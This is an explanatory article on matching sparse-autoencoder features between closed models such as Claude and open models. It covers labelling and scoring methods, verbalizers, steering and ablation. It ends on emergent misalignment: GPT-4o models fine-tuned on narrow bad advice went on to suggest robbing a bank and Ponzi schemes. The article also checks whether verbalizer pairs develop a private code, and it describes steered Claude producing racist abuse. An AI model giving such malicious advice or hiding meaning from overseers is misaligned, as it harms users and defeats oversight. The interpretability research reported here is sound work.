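Some features can't be labelled from the texts that activate them. One feature in Pythia fired on function words and punctuation marks, and the labelling model found no pattern in them. When given the tokens the feature promoted, which included "her", "she" and "herself", the model labelled it as a feature for female pronouns. Two such features in different models could have the same effect on output but no text-based label to connect them.

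### How researchers score a label

A label can be too broad or too narrow. In EleutherAI's example, a feature fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. The feature has perfect specificity for this label because it fires only on "stop", but poor sensitivity because it doesn't fire on most uses of the word. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The feature has perfect sensitivity for this label, but lower specificity because it also fires after "won't".

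*Simulation* was the original scoring method, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. A language model reads the label $L$ and a text, and guesses the feature's activation on each token, $\hat g_L(t)$. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the feature's real activations:

$$\text{Sim}(L, j) = \mathrm{corr}_t\big(\hat g_L(t),\; g_j(t)\big)$$

Simulation takes a lot of compute, and it tends to score broad labels too highly. A simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" could predict activation on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation, even if the feature fires on only some of them.

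*Detection* is the easier task of predicting whether a feature fires anywhere in a text. For each feature, EleutherAI took five texts from each tenth of the activation range and added 20 random texts on which the feature didn't fire. A judge model received the label and five of these texts at a time, and picked the ones that should activate the feature. Scoring five texts took fewer than 800 prompt tokens, compared with about 24,000 for simulation.

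A third method, *fuzzing*, marks tokens in texts that activate the feature. Some texts have the active tokens marked and others have random inactive tokens marked, and the judge has to say which texts are marked correctly. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. However, the judge was very poor at spotting the wrongly marked texts, so a good fuzzing score may show only that the judge recognised the topic.

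All three methods measure specificity better than sensitivity. A random text rarely contains the word "stop", so even the overly broad label correctly rules out nearly all the texts that don't activate the feature. EleutherAI suggests using harder texts, such as those that activate features with similar decoder directions.

*Generation* gets closer to measuring sensitivity. A language model writes new texts to fit the label, and the score is the share that activate the feature. When EleutherAI asked for ten texts per label, none of the texts activated the feature for a significant fraction of the labels. The model can also miss part of a concept. Given the label "the word 'stop'", it might write only sentences with "don't stop", and the score would be too high if the feature responds only to that phrase.

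### Testing a closed feature's label on open features

To match features with these methods, the matcher starts with the closed feature's label and a shortlist of open candidates, found by searching labels or by running the published excerpts through the open model. The matcher then tests each candidate for specificity and sensitivity. To measure specificity, the matcher samples texts that activate the candidate and uses a judge model to count how many fit the closed label. To measure sensitivity, the matcher collects or generates texts that fit the closed label and counts how many activate the candidate.

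The table shows **invented** results for the label "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", with 50 texts in each test.

| Open candidate | Its firing texts that fit the label | Texts about the bridge that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges and tunnels | 1 (2%) | 9 (18%) |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 4 (8%) | 48 (96%) |
| The phrase "Golden Gate" | 33 (66%) | 49 (98%) |
| Photographs of the bridge | 47 (94%) | 11 (22%) |

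The Bay Area feature fires on nearly every text about the bridge, but also on many other texts. It could be the single broad feature that a smaller dictionary has in place of several narrow ones. The photograph feature covers only a narrow part of what the Claude feature covers. The phrase feature does best on the two tests combined, although the control texts about Golden Gate Park might still rule it out.

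Detection alone would be a poor test for the Bay Area feature. The judge would recognise only 8% of its firing texts as fitting the label and would correctly reject nearly all the random silent ones, for an average of about 54%, barely better than guessing. A low detection score therefore doesn't rule out a broad counterpart, and the matcher should look at the results for firing and silent texts separately.

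#### Comparing the closed label with the candidate's own

A raw score is hard to interpret, because some features are difficult to predict even from a good label. A matcher can put it on a common scale by also scoring the candidate's own label and a set of unrelated labels. If $B(L, j)$ is the score of label $L$ on open feature *j*, $L_i$ is the closed label, $L_j$ is the candidate's own label and $B_0$ is the average score of the unrelated labels, then:

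$$T_{ij} = \frac{B(L_i, j) - B_0}{B(L_j, j) - B_0}$$

A ratio of 1 means the closed label predicts the open feature as well as the feature's own label does, and 0 means it does no better than an unrelated label. For example, if the feature's own label scores 0.80, the closed label 0.74 and unrelated labels 0.50, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio is unreliable when the feature's own label scores little better than unrelated ones, in which case the matcher should relabel the feature first.

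#### Testing the open label on the closed feature

Outsiders can also test an open candidate's label on Claude's published excerpts. A simulator uses the label to predict the shading and is scored on how well its prediction fits. For example, given the label "bridges and tunnels", it would predict shading on the word "tunnel" in Golden Gate excerpts, where there might be none. This test is still too easy for broad labels because it never includes a whole text on which Claude's feature is inactive.

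Differences in wording and detail can distort both tests, as they can a label search, so it again helps to have one language model relabel both features. The model should get the same number of examples for each feature, at similar activation levels. Each new label is then a prediction about the other feature. Half of the closed feature's excerpts should be left out of the labeling and kept for testing, because a label is not independent of the excerpts it came from.

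### An early test of swapped descriptions

The label swap in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) was an early experiment of this kind. The study's SAEs worked on text embeddings, with one vector per scientific abstract, rather than on a language model's token-by-token activations. One dictionary came from about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and the other from about 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. The same OpenAI embedding model produced all the vectors, so the researchers could compare directions between the two dictionaries.

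GPT-4o wrote each feature's description from the five abstracts that activated it most strongly and some that didn't activate it. GPT-4o-mini then read the description and six other abstracts, three of which activated the feature. For each abstract, it rated its confidence that the feature was active from −1 (certainly inactive) to +1 (certainly active). The researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between these ratings and whether the feature was actually active. They also calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of active abstracts that GPT-4o-mini found with the share of its positive predictions that were right.

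For the swap, they took a family of eight features about machine learning from the astronomy dictionary and found the closest direction to each in the machine-learning dictionary. They then replaced each feature's description with that of its match and repeated the prediction test. Pearson correlation fell by an average of 0.07, as mentioned earlier, and F1 fell by 0.06.

| Astronomy feature | Cosine with its match | Activation similarity | Change in F1 | Change in Pearson |
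|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Generative adversarial networks | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformers | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Artificial neural networks | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Automation and machine learning | 0.90 | 0.77 | −0.25 | −0.47 |
| Gaussian processes | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Regression analysis | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.01 |

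Six of the eight descriptions transferred with almost no loss, and the other two account for nearly all of the small average fall. Oddly, the largest loss was for the pair with the most similar directions and activations, whose matched description was about automation in computational processes. Swapping the descriptions of the neural-network features caused no loss, even though their activation similarity was only 0.02.

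The test was probably too easy to show whether two features truly matched or only shared a topic. Few astronomy abstracts are about neural networks, so almost any description that mentions neural networks would separate three abstracts about them from three random ones. Each feature was also tested on only six abstracts, so one changed guess can alter the score a great deal. The experiment is evidence that descriptions can transfer between dictionaries, but it covers only eight features and one embedding model, so we can't use it to estimate the loss when matching Claude's features with Llama's.

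### How accurate labels are now

Matching with labels can't be more reliable than the labels themselves. Anthropic's evidence on this is mainly about specificity. Templeton and colleagues could measure it directly in an earlier, smaller model by choosing features for clear-cut sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. That doesn't work for abstract concepts, which is why they relied on Claude 3 Opus's grades for Claude 3 Sonnet. The full scale is:

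| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text around it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

A matcher can use the same scale to grade an open candidate's activations against Claude's label. Claude 3 Opus is an old model, so a fair comparison would use a current model to grade both the open feature's activations and Anthropic's published samples from each level.

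Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty with sensitivity. Measuring it on ordinary text requires finding passages that contain the concept without using the feature to search for them, which is hard when the concept is rare. If the concept appears once in ten million tokens, a random sample would need about a billion tokens to contain a hundred examples. Recent studies avoid this search by producing texts meant to contain the concept, so they provide the best available evidence on sensitivity, though only for open models.

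#### Testing labels by experiment

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system that tests several possible labels for a feature before settling on one. GPT-5 reads ten top-activating examples and proposes four hypotheses about what the feature responds to. It then writes a test text for each hypothesis, runs the text through the target model and checks the feature's activation. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another text.

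The SAGE paper compared its labels with Neuronpedia labels that GPT-5 had written in a single step from the same examples. The comparison covered ten features per layer, from four layers in each of three open models. *Generative accuracy* is the share of texts written from a label that activate the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of its top ten examples. Averaged over the twelve layers, it was 30% for the Neuronpedia labels and 59% for SAGE's. *Predictive accuracy*, a simulation score on held-out examples, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

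The difference between these two measures matters for matching because a label can describe existing examples fairly well and still be wrong about what triggers the feature. For instance, Neuronpedia described one Qwen3-4B feature as responding to English contractions that end in "n't". SAGE's test sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and the feature turned out to respond to "can't". The broad label had fit the examples because it covers "can't".

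SAGE can also find the limits of a concept. It confirmed that a feature in Gemma-2-2B fires on code that locks shared data in Python, C++ and Java, but not on a sentence about turning the lock on a door. An outsider can't run these experiments on Claude, but could add the published label of a Claude feature to the hypotheses for an open feature and use SAGE to try to disprove it.

#### Training a model to write labels

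*SAEExplainer* trains a language model to label features, using activations as the training signal. This explainer receives a feature's direction as an extra input and proposes several labels. Another model writes texts to fit each label, and running those texts through the target model measures how strongly they activate the feature. Training teaches the explainer to prefer labels whose texts strongly activate the feature over labels that only sound plausible.

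The study tested two layers each of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia's default labels, from GPT-4o-mini, had an average generative accuracy of 27%. Labels from GPT-5 averaged 41%, those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%, and SAEExplainer's 49%. Even SAEExplainer's labels failed to yield a strongly activating text about half the time.

Neuronpedia's "web development" label for the Gemma-2-9B Dart feature mentioned earlier was one of the clearest failures. A text about HTML buttons fitted the label but gave an activation of zero. A text based on SAEExplainer's label, which referred to Dart and its libraries, gave an activation of 135.5. The highest activation in Neuronpedia's stored examples was 80.6, so top-activating examples may not include the texts that activate a feature most.

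Newer labelling models make similar mistakes. GPT-5 labelled a Llama feature as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The examples fitted both descriptions. If a feature in the closed dictionary had a label about verbs, this film-title feature would look like a promising match until the matcher tested it on ordinary verbs.

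*SAEExplainer* also measured how often features with very different directions received similar labels. In a sample of 2,000 Llama features, this rate was 15.9% for the default Neuronpedia labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as technical terms for web development and design, and another as technical terms for databases and software development. SAEExplainer described the first as HTML and CSS layout code and the second as code that fills or migrates databases. Relabelling the open dictionary's features this way should remove many false candidates before further testing.

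On Gemma-2-9B, the explainer's three main scores all peaked 30% of the way through the model and dipped at the halfway point, where people matching Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4o features are most likely to look.

#### Models that explain their own features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether a model can describe its own features better than other models can. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to label its SAE features from their directions, using Neuronpedia's labels as targets. On 1,550 held-out features, a judge gave its labels an average of 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with Neuronpedia's. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5.

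Agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't make a label correct, so Li and colleagues also ran simulations that used the labels to predict activations. Predictions from the trained model's labels had an average correlation of 0.451 with the real activations, slightly higher than the 0.433 for the Neuronpedia labels the model was trained on. Both sets of labels left most of the variation in activations unpredicted.

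Other models, including a larger one, did worse at explaining Llama's features. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 for agreement and 0.406 in simulation. Llama 3.1 70B has activations of a different size, so it needed a linear map from the smaller model's activations to its own. It scored 63.9 for agreement when the map started from random values. When Li and colleagues first fitted the map to both models' activations on the same web text, the score rose to 74.1, which recovered much of the loss.

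Passing a generation test is probably stronger evidence for a match than failing is against it. If, for example, 40% of true counterparts and 2% of wrong candidates pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 20, while a failure only reduces them to about 0.6 times their previous value. These rates are invented, but the 40% is in line with how often good labels work on their own features. It is therefore reasonable to take a pass seriously and to keep a failed candidate if other evidence supports it.

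### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, learn to describe activations by testing how well each activation can be reconstructed from its description. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one word in its prompt and describes it, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor is trained to reduce its errors.

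The main measure is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}|^2}{\text{average of } |\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}|^2}$$

Here **h** is the real activation, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Initial training of both parts on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written gave a score of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

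The two parts could in principle develop a private code, since the reconstruction goal doesn't require ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Someone who uses these descriptions to match features should therefore rely on their themes.

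#### Using one model's verbalizer on another model's features

A verbalizer learns to describe whole activations, but Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, found that it can also describe a single SAE feature when given the feature's decoder direction. A small 2026 trial, *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language*, tested whether a verbalizer for one model could describe features from another. It used 45 features from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a verbalizer for layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B.

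The two models' activations have different dimensions, so the author fitted a linear map **M** from Qwen to Gemma. Both models read the same 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 200 of which were held out for testing. If $\mathbf{q}_s$ and $\mathbf{g}_s$ are the average Qwen and Gemma activations on sentence *s*, the map minimises:

$$\sum_s |\mathbf{g}_s - \mathbf{M}\mathbf{q}_s|^2 + 100\,|\mathbf{M}|^2$$

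The right-hand term keeps the map's entries small, a technique called ridge regression. On the held-out sentences, the mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.868 with Gemma's real ones. The author then multiplied each Qwen feature's direction by **M** and gave the result to Gemma's verbalizer.

The author scored the descriptions by comparing them with those from Qwen's own verbalizer. The measure, called *lift*, is the similarity between the two descriptions of the same feature minus the average similarity to Qwen's descriptions of the other features. The average lift was 0.163. Mixing in an average Gemma activation to make the input more like the verbalizer's training inputs raised it to 0.209. Both results were clearly above zero, so the map preserved some information about individual features.

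Some of the details did not match. Neuronpedia's label for one Qwen feature was "food and recipes", but Gemma's verbalizer described it as being about preparing mushrooms. Someone with only that description would search for a much narrower feature. The map may have shifted the meaning, or the verbalizer may have added a false detail, as verbalizers often do.

The trial is encouraging but limited. The features covered such different subjects, including war, music and medicine, that a description could achieve a positive lift just by getting the general subject right. The author didn't test whether the descriptions predicted when the features fire. The cosine of 0.868 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because average activations for whole sentences may be similar anyway. Finally, Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, but the map came from only 800 sentences. A ridge map discards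 any part of a feature's direction outside the space those sentences cover, so more text might give better descriptions.

#### Why this doesn't work on a closed model

An outsider would need two things to describe one of Claude's features with Gemma's verbalizer. They would need Claude's activations to fit the map between the two models, and the feature's decoder direction to put through that map. Anthropic publishes neither. The shading on an excerpt can't replace the activations because it shows only the strength of one feature, and fitting the map requires the whole activation vector.

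Other ways of transferring labels also require access to a model's internals. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) aligns an unlabelled model's internal space with a "Concept Atlas", a space whose concepts people have already labelled, so that the labels carry over to the new model. This avoids training a new SAE but still requires access to the new model's internal space. SAEExplainer and the explainers of Li and colleagues take a feature's direction as input, so outsiders can use them only on the model whose dictionary is open.

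Anthropic could help without releasing activations or directions. It has already trained verbalizers for several Claude models, so it could run these verbalizers on the decoder directions of those models' SAE features and publish the descriptions. Outsiders could then test each description on open features as they would an ordinary label, giving more weight to its theme than to its details.

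## Comparing the effects of steering

Labels and excerpts show what text a feature responds to, while steering tests how the feature affects what the model writes. Anthropic published steering demonstrations for several of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, and someone matching features can try the same prompts on an open model while raising or lowering a candidate feature's activation.

### How clamping works

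Templeton and colleagues steer by *clamping*, which means holding one feature at a fixed value on every token and leaving the rest of the activations **x** as they were. Write $A_i(\mathbf{x})$ for the feature's normal activation on a token, $M_i$ for its highest activation in the SAE's training data, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ for its decoder direction scaled to length 1. The later layers then receive:

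$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(sM_i - A_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

Here *s* is the published strength, so "10 times maximum" means *s* = 10.

The amount that clamping adds to a feature depends on how strongly the feature was already firing. Suppose a feature's maximum activation is 8. Clamping it to 5 times that maximum adds 40 wherever it is inactive and 34 where it was firing at 6. Clamping it to half its maximum adds 4 wherever it is inactive but removes 4 where it was firing at 8. To avoid such reversals, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) added the same amount in every context, at the final token only.

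Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally fire together, while clamping changes only one.

### The published demonstrations

Each demonstration gives a prompt, a strength and an output, usually beside the output without steering. These are the most useful for matching:

| Claude feature | Prompt | Strength | Without steering | With steering |
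|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | A question about Claude's physical form | 10 | Claude describes itself as an AI | Claude claims to be the bridge |
| Code error | A correct Python function that adds 1 and 2 | 3 | No error | An invented error message |
| Code error | The same function with `right` misspelt | −5 | An error message | 3, as if the code were correct |
| Code error | The misspelt version, with an extra `>>>` at the end | −5 | An error message | The function rewritten without the mistake |
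| Addition | A function that multiplies 1 by 2 | 5 | 2 | 3, with an explanation that the function adds |

The programming demonstrations are the easiest to repeat because the expected output is precise, but they aren't enough on their own to identify a matching feature. A feature for error messages in the open model's dictionary might produce an error message when clamped up and suppress one when clamped down, as Claude's code-error feature does. The published excerpts would help rule out that feature as a match, because Claude's feature fires on faulty code that contains no error message.

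The strongest argument for steering evidence is that it tests a label in new conditions. Templeton and colleagues interpreted their features from texts on which the features fired, then steered them on prompts where the features were inactive. A label that only summarised the original texts could easily have failed this test. Example texts can't test a label this way, because the feature is active in all of them.

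The vision study by Ferrando and colleagues went furthest, steering on a blank image, which contains no concepts. Random directions of the same length and the directions of other features produced much worse labels, so the labels depended on the particular feature. However, labels from steering were worse than labels from top-activating images at predicting when the feature fires. In Gemma 3, images generated from steering labels activated the feature more strongly than a random image 67.5% of the time, compared with 72–79% for labels from top-activating images and 79–84% for labels from both kinds of evidence. Steering therefore works best alongside example texts.

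### Repeating a demonstration on an open model

A fair repeat has to give the candidate feature a chance to fail:

1. Check that the open model's normal output resembles Claude's. If it doesn't report an error for the misspelt function, clamping can't remove one.
2. Decide what counts as success, and write at least ten versions of the prompt. For the addition feature, use numbers whose sum and product differ, so 2 and 2 won't do.
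3. Steer the candidate up and down at a range of strengths, stopping where the text breaks down.
4. Run the same prompts without steering, with random directions of the same length, and with the candidate's nearest neighbours in the open dictionary.
5. Shuffle the outputs and ask raters to judge them without knowing which feature or strength produced each one.
6. Use half the prompts to choose the best strength for each candidate and control, then compare them on the other half.

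The hardest controls to distinguish from a true match are features with closely related meanings. For example, a feature for the San Francisco Bay Area might also make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering with a feature for an unrelated landmark is also useful. If the model then claims to be the Eiffel Tower, claiming to be a landmark is a general effect of strong steering, and only which landmark the model claims to be is evidence for a match.

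Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* why testing a single steering strength is not enough. They steered a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Strongly suppressing the feature reduced this to 3.1%, as expected from the label. Amplifying it also reduced disclaimers, to 34.4% at a medium strength and zero at a high one, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. A matcher who tried only high amplification would conclude that the feature prevents disclaimers.

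Part of that change was damage to the text. At the medium strength, only 12 of 96 replies had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for loops and very short replies flagged none of the 96 steered replies. Raters should therefore judge coherence separately from the expected effect, and a measure of vocabulary variety is a useful backup.

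The effect was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where suppressing the disclaimer feature raised the share of replies in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100% and left 88.9% of replies intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further clean cases, but Qwen's text often broke down before its style changed. It is still unknown how often features have second effects like this that their labels don't describe.

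Random directions can also degrade the output. In Qwen, strong random pushes reduced vocabulary variety by about a third. A candidate therefore has to produce the predicted change more often than random pushes of the same size.

### Strengths don't carry over between models

The same number can be a tiny push in one model and a large one in another, because models' activations differ in size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the typical length of the activation vector in the layer they steered:

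| Model | Typical activation length | Strongest standard push | Push as a share of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 10 | 29% |

A push of 10 is 29% of the typical activation length in Llama but only 0.6% in Qwen. Outsiders can't calculate the percentage for Claude because Anthropic hasn't published $M_i$. Anthropic also rescales Claude's activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions, which is also unpublished.

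Even using shares wouldn't make models fully comparable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature in each of the three models for the style the model falls into when asked open-ended questions about its interests. In Llama, a push of 29% brought this style into 50–80% of replies to unrelated requests, such as one for a soup recipe, and the text stayed coherent. Gemma's text became incoherent before this could happen.

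A matcher can instead compare the direction of change. If clamping Claude's code-error feature up produces errors and clamping it down removes them, the open candidate should do the same at some pair of strengths. The matcher can also compare the order in which effects appear as strength rises. A model might mention the Golden Gate Bridge at a low strength, claim to be the bridge at a higher one, and repeat a single word at a still higher one. Anthropic published results at too few strengths per feature to establish such an order for Claude, but OpenAI's curves for GPT-4o's persona features show more of the order.

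*Side effects* are harder to use. Duan measured them for 300 features in each of four open models. One measure was stability, which compares the change in the model's output scores in each context, $\Delta_c$, with the average change over all *n* contexts, $\bar\Delta$:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\big|\cos(\Delta_c,\bar\Delta)\big|$$

A stability of 1 means that the changes in every context lie along the same line. On new text, the groups of features Duan compared had an average stability of 0.80–0.88 in Pythia-70M, 0.54–0.61 in GPT-2, and about 0.17–0.22 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan steered all four models at the same nominal strength, so differences in the size of their activations may explain part of the gap. Even so, the low values are a good reason to test a candidate on more than one prompt.

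The other measure was collateral spread, the number of features in a later layer that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Duan tried to predict both measures from statistics available before steering, such as how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is. In GPT-2, the features predicted to steer cleanly did better on both measures. In Pythia they did better only on stability, and in Gemma and Llama only on collateral spread. The most useful predictor also differed between models.

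The side effects of steering depend heavily on the model and dictionary. Two features for the same concept could have quite different side effects, so a difference is weak evidence against matching them. An unusual side effect that appears in both models but in none of the controls would be much stronger evidence for a match.

### Different features can have the same effect

Suppose an open candidate passes every test. It could still be a different feature from Claude's, because a model's later layers may respond in the same way to different changes. For a small push **v**, the change in the model's output scores is roughly **Jv**, where the matrix **J** records how sensitive each score is to each dimension of the activations. If $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$ for some direction $\mathbf{v}_0$, then:

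$$\mathbf{J}(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{v}_0) = \mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}$$

For example, if a model has three dimensions and its later layers ignore the third, the steering vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same effect on the output, although their cosine similarity is only about 0.2.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B using directions for traits such as formality and politeness rather than SAE features. Adding a random direction at right angles to the original changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also derived two directions for each trait by different methods. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

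The pair with a cosine of −0.54 looks like the most striking case, but the comparison is informative only if both directions clearly change the output relative to no steering. Two directions that do little would also have similar effects. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on this result, but it holds exactly only for small changes to the activations, and Anthropic's clamps are often large.

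Steering two different features in Claude's dictionary can produce similar effects. When a user asks Claude to forget a word, it normally claims to have done so. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for internal conflicts to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Someone who had only this demonstration could easily match an honesty feature from an open dictionary to Claude's internal-conflict feature.

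A successful repeat is still informative, because many plausible directions fail to steer the model. For each of seven features that steered well, Templeton and colleagues built an alternative direction from one or two pairs of example texts. The alternative worked about as well as the feature in two cases. In the other five, including code errors and sycophancy, it didn't usefully steer the model at any strength they tried.

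#### Selected demonstrations

The published demonstrations are also successes that the researchers chose to show. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature, and they describe the rewriting of faulty code as sensitive to the details of the prompt. Anthropic gives no success rate over a large set of prompts for any of these demonstrations.

Publishing only selected examples can make an unreliable steering effect look dependable. If steering a feature works on 20% of prompts, someone who tries ten prompts has an 89% chance of finding at least one success to publish. A truly matching feature in the open dictionary, with the same 20% success rate, would still fail to reproduce the effect on most prompts. Failure on one prompt is therefore weak evidence against a match, but consistent failure across many prompts and steering strengths is stronger evidence.

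### What a feature can cause and what it normally causes

Clamping a feature to a high value tests *sufficiency*, which is whether activating the feature is enough to produce a behaviour. *Necessity* is whether the behaviour depends on the feature when the model runs normally. To test this, researchers set the feature to zero on text where it fires and check whether the behaviour weakens or disappears.

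The difference between what a feature can cause under steering and what it causes without steering matters most for alarming features. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself. They caution that this doesn't mean Claude would say racist things in normal operation. Finding a feature with the same effect in an open dictionary would show that both models can produce such text when steered, but not that the matched features cause any offensive reply either model gives on its own.

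Clamping the code-error feature to −5 times its maximum does more than remove it, because the encoder never produces negative activations. The resulting answer of 3 shows that the feature's direction can control how Claude treats the mistake. A negative clamp doesn't test whether the feature is necessary, though, because Claude might respond differently if the feature were merely absent.

Anthropic published a few results from setting features to zero, and outsiders can try to repeat them on an open model. In one, Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features whose removal most affected the answer, "Sacramento", were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, removing the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. An open model's California feature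 that affects the first answer but has little effect on the second would resemble Claude's in function as well as topic. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked.

Removing one feature can also fail to reveal its role when other features compensate for it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. At a moderate strength, suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but replaced its contents with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with none of 360 when they suppressed other sets of three features with a push of the same size. Someone matching features who tested these three one at a time would wrongly conclude that none mattered for recipes.

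Whether a feature is causally necessary depends on the dictionary as well as the model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word or other token, because what they represent is clear. They deleted these features in 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer. In 178 of them, this lowered the model's score for the token significantly more than deleting comparable features did. The effects were often small, and for ordinary nouns only 13% of features changed the score by more than 0.1.

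Cho and colleagues also checked how far the token fell in the model's ranking of possible outputs. They counted it as recovered if its rank number no more than doubled, with some allowance for tokens near the top. In Gemma-3-1B, tokens were recovered 91% of the time with features from a Gemma Scope dictionary and 68% with features from a dictionary of another type. The language model was the same, so the difference came from the dictionaries. With Llama Scope, recovery was 96–98%, but those dictionaries belong to different language models, so the higher rate could come from the dictionaries, the models or both.

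Removing a Claude feature could have a larger or smaller effect than removing its open counterpart, even if both models used the concept in the same way. One dictionary might concentrate the concept in a single feature, while the other spreads it over several that can replace one another. Before rejecting a candidate because removing it has little effect, a matcher should remove it together with its nearest neighbours, and repeat the test with a second dictionary for the same model if one is available.

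## Findings from GPT-4o and Claude traced in open models

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, repeated one of Anthropic's dictionary experiments on an open model in 2023. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* had split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. For *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a different one-layer model. After excluding features that almost never fired, Nanda checked the first eight and could interpret six. One responded to headlines in title case. Another responded to phrases like "and I" and made the model more likely to continue with "'ll".

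Nanda concluded that Anthropic's core results seemed to replicate, meaning that the method had again produced interpretable features. Nanda did not look for the counterpart of any particular Anthropic feature. About 60% of Nanda's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7% of Anthropic's. The encoder weights of these rare features nearly all pointed in the same direction, and an SAE trained from a different random start learned nearly the same direction (cosine 0.96). Nanda could find no meaning in it, so a direction can evidently recur across training runs without representing a concept that anyone can name. Anthropic later examined the problem in a research note by Templeton, Batson and Henighan, *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*.

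Researchers have since tested findings from GPT-4o and Claude in open models by running similar experiments and checking whether similar features play the same part.

### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after GPT-4o models they had trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues got the same result with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health and law. When they asked a GPT-4o model trained on wrong car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

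To find the features involved, they ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the harmful training, and calculated the change in each feature's average activation:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

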